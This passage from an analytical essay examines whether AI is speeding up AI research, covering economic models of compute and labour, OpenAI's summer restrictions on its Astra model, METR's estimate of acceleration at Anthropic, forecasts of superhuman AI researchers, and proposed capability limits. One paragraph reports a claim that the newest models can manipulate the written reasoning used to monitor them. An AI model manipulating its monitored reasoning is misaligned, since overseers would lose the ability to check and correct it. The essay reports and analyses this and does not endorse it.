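Measuring *r* requires knowing how fast both efficiency and effort have grown, and effort is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 9.5 doublings of efficiency. If total research effort doubled 8 times in that period, *r* was about 1.2, and if it doubled 12 times, *r* was about 0.8. Researchers outside the companies can't tell which is closer, because effort includes experiments as well as people, and the companies don't publish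 how much they spend on each. The GPT-2 figure also may not apply to larger models, because GPT-2 is a very modest target by 2026 standards and some methods help large models more than small ones.

To avoid some of these problems, Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much a better model would have to raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself. They measured models' ability with Epoch AI's general index of benchmark results and found that each extra point would need to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that the actual gain has been around 9% a point since coding agents arrived.

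GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch AI's index. To meet the threshold of 15% a point, the step from Sol to Astra would have to make research about 75% more productive, since 1.15⁴ is about 1.75. At 9% a point, the gain would be 41%. The loop would then speed up research substantially, but the effect would fade without more staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues, who published this rough calculation in September, stress that the gain per point seems to have been growing and might soon pass the threshold. The calculation relies on engineers' own reports, which are as open to error as those in METR's first trial.

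### Combining agents with experiments

Both of Altman's main grounds enter the model through research effort. Coding agents add labour, and the buildout adds compute on which to run experiments. Economists often combine two such inputs with a formula that assumes a constant elasticity of substitution:

*F* = [*γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

Here *F* is effective research effort, *K* is research compute, *L* is labour and *γ* is the weight on compute. The elasticity *σ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements when *σ* is below 1, so a shortage of either limits *F*, and substitutes when *σ* is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other.

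If the weights are equal and *σ* is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/(0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*). If agents multiply a company's research labour by ten and its compute stays the same, output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times its old level. Tripling compute as well raises output to 4.6 times its old level. The table compares these results with those for higher elasticities.

| Change in inputs | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
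|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times the labour | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 times the labour and 3 times the compute | 4.6 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

In the left-hand column, extra labour can at most double output unless the company gets more chips, much as Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up only part of a job. Agents and data centres together would then raise output far more than agents alone. In the right-hand column, agents can keep raising output on a fixed stock of chips.

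An explosion through software alone therefore depends heavily on *σ*. Whitfill and Wu show that if *σ* is above 1, an explosion happens whenever *φ* + *λ* exceeds 1, which is the same as *r* exceeding 1. If *σ* is below 1, an explosion happens only if *φ* exceeds 1, meaning that each improvement makes further improvements easier to find. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI, so Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible.

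### Can labour replace compute?

A team with more time to think can design better experiments, test ideas on small models and drop weak ideas before using any compute on them. *TasteVal* gives some direct support for this, because the best model needed less than half as much GPU time as the best human expert to reach the same scores. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out may require an expensive run. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill raised this problem in 2025, as did Whitfill and Wu.

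Whitfill and Wu tried to answer this question with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate of *σ* was 2.58, which would make a software-only explosion possible.

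But leading models also became much larger over the same period, so an experiment close to the size of the best model required more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need raw computing power or large experiments.

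The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had the split between research and training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and assumed the same one-to-three ratio for every company and year. They warn that if the ratio changed much, the lower estimate could be badly wrong. They also assumed that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, which is reasonable for those years. But this means the data show how people and chips work together, and may not apply to vast numbers of agents.

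Some other models give a clearer answer only because they assume one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets *σ* at 1 and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of American research spending. Ten times the labour would then produce five times the research. But much of that spending is in fields that use far less computing than AI research does. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make algorithmic progress depend on investment in compute, which rules out a software-only singularity by assumption. Their model can help estimate what would happen if the buildout slowed, but it can't show that agents need the buildout.

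A newer paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), sets aside compute shortages and examines when AI labour can replace human labour. It divides research into tasks AI can do and tasks only people can do, and treats the two as complements. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers, but they are of little use while the human tasks remain undone. Making the software more capable reduces the number of those tasks. If each doubling of the technology cut the human share by 30%, a share of 40% would fall to 28% after one doubling and about 20% after two. The recent tests suggest that choosing questions and interpreting results would be among the last tasks AI could take over, in which case cheaper tokens alone would do little to keep the loop going.

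OpenAI's view is closer to that of the researchers who expect a shortage of compute. In its September report, OpenAI called compute "another gating factor for progress" and said it might become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. The company has an interest in saying so because it is asking investors to pay for data centres, but it also knows better than outsiders which of its experiments are waiting for chips.

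### Loops through chips and money

AI could improve chips as well as software. If AI helps engineers design a chip that does twice as much computing for the same power, the new chips can run more AI researchers to work on the next design. This loop relieves the shortage of compute that could stop the software loop. It is much slower, though, because new chips must be manufactured and installed before they help, while better software can run on every chip the company already has.

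The investment loop that Altman described in 2025 also supplies more compute. For this reason, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, treats AI revenue as one of the signs to watch. The loop has been fast at Anthropic, where compute spending has grown fourfold a year, according to You. It reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Investors can also keep the loop going for a while by lending against expected revenue, as they have for OpenAI.

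*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a further stage, an "industrial explosion", in which AI makes industry expand faster and faster. Altman's robots that build data centres belong to this stage.

Cunningham and colleagues explain how several weak loops can add up to a strong one. They measure each link in a loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. A loop's strength is the product of its links, and progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. Suppose that existing algorithms help researchers find new ones with a strength of 0.5. In a second loop, a 1% gain in algorithms makes models 0.8% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of new discoveries by 0.5%. The second loop's strength is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, which brings the total to 0.9, so progress fades. If revenue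 from better models pays for enough extra compute to add another 0.2, the total rises to 1.1 and progress accelerates.

Altman's two grounds therefore make a better case together than either does alone. But acceleration that has to wait for money and power stations still fits the gradual reading. The strengths also change, so a loop that passes the threshold this year could fall back below it if power or data ran short.

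### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August

OpenAI restricted part of the loop in response to the Hugging Face break-in. After the company shut down and then restored its training service on 20 July, the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new rules. Between then and 6 August, most of the reinforcement learning compute still used for the Astra class of models went to testing safety and security improvements.

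On 7 August, OpenAI moved Astra into more secure research systems because early evidence suggested it might have reached the Critical level for cyber-security. Over the following week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that the other models had nearly three times as much compute as Astra before the change, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The figures cover reinforcement learning, not all of OpenAI's research.

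Researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips, as one would expect if OpenAI had more ideas than compute to test them. This gives some support to the view that agents alone cannot speed up research very far. The support is limited because a company paying for expensive chips will always try to use them. OpenAI has not said whether the new experiments were nearly as valuable as the ones they replaced.

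The same figures show that people controlled which models OpenAI trained. They acted on preliminary evidence when they imposed the August restriction, and it took effect within days. But it hardly changed how much reinforcement learning the company did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* calls the result a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. Slowing research as a whole would have required a limit on total compute, or something like the broader shutdown in July.

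In an essay that Kahn describes, Jakub Pachocki predicted that progress would "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", because the newest models can manipulate the written reasoning that OpenAI uses to check on them. None of the formulas above includes this bottleneck. Unlike a chip shortage, it slows progress only if people choose to hold back when they aren't confident in their monitoring.

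### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement of acceleration is METR's study of Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

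The doubling comes mainly from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which includes models the company has not released. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check it, and METR says that much of it was open to more than one interpretation.

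Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, used the report to revise its predictions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Crediting AI with 80% of a doubling gives the same figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7.

Making progress 1.7 times as fast is a larger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because employees are only one of the inputs. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research has proposed a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, progress 1.7 times as fast would require 2.6 times the labour. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI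 was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work four times as fast. A 2.6-fold increase is well short of that, but still remarkable.

The estimate surprised the forecasters themselves. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had barely changed their predictions in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They relied mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers, extrapolating the gain above normal speed. For example, if programmers work at 1.5 times normal speed and the gain of 0.5 doubles every six months, they reach twice normal speed after six months and three times after a year. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November.

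In November, all of the update's authors predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if the companies did not deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather depend on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Several simple extrapolations gave dates from the middle of 2027 to the middle of 2028. Their main model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the median moved later.

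The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because most of them depend on recent data from Anthropic. If the index exaggerates the company's progress, or the last few months were unusual, several of the forecasts will be wrong together. Discarding simulations also leaves only those that a model rated as very unlikely, and a model that gave such a low probability to what has already happened may be wrong about what happens next. The authors published quickly and acknowledged that their calculations might contain errors, but doubted that these would change the main conclusions.

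The loop accelerates itself only if the speed-up keeps growing as the models improve, without needing more and more compute. A speed-up of 1.7 times does not yet prove that. An increase from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November would fit this pattern, but METR did not measure the May figure the same way.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that METR had left out the compute used for experiments. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, a sensible company will give them about twice as many chips to test the extra ideas. In Greenblatt's model, AI labour then accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. AI's share of the whole acceleration falls from 80% to 44%, and research compute accounts for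 another 36%.

Under this division, AI's own contribution would make Anthropic's progress about 1.4 times as fast (2^0.44), rather than 1.7 times. If we also start from METR's lower estimate, which includes other companies' models, the figure would be about 1.2 times.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic could get more research chips without the price rising. Chips were scarce in 2026, so for each extra one the company probably had to pay more or turn away more customers. Anthropic would then have added fewer chips, and AI would deserve more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates that the price would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute to restore METR's 80%. Staff comments in METR's report support the general point. One researcher said that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute still were.

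METR may have counted the extra compute as an effect of AI because Anthropic would have had less use for it without agents. Both ways of counting are reasonable. Including the chips that AI made worth buying gives a better measure of what AI has changed, while the smaller figure, which leaves them out, is more relevant to whether the loop could run on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli concludes that limits on research compute would slow the loop more than METR's division suggests.

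Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought METR's result should have surprised nobody, because the companies had been saying similar things for months. He reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also stressed METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop the acceleration, but regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind it. That finding doesn't contradict Tadepalli, because experiments may not hold Anthropic back while it can keep buying compute.

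The acceleration may also have begun for reasons that have little to do with AI systems doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, which Epoch AI attributed to the arrival of reasoning models. A new method of this kind can raise the growth rate once without making it rise again. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since.

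METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), may be the most relevant for judging Altman's remark in July. METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for accelerating research, though Anthropic had concluded otherwise. AI may therefore have been speeding up research considerably at one leading company ten days before the *Relentless* interview came out, and OpenAI's staff use agents in similar ways. But the evidence concerns a competitor, and Altman could not have seen METR's analysis when he spoke.

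### The proposal of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

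Proposing such limits makes sense only if you believe people can still stop at them. So four months after announcing the singularity, Altman evidently thought that companies set the pace of AI progress and could choose a slower one. The summer's restrictions partly support him, since OpenAI's staff did hold back its strongest model when they decided to. But a limit on one company's models would free chips for its competitors, just as OpenAI's restrictions on Astra freed chips for its other models, so there is good reason to want an agreement.

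An agreement would also need a measure that every company accepts. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and better predictions would lower it. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.
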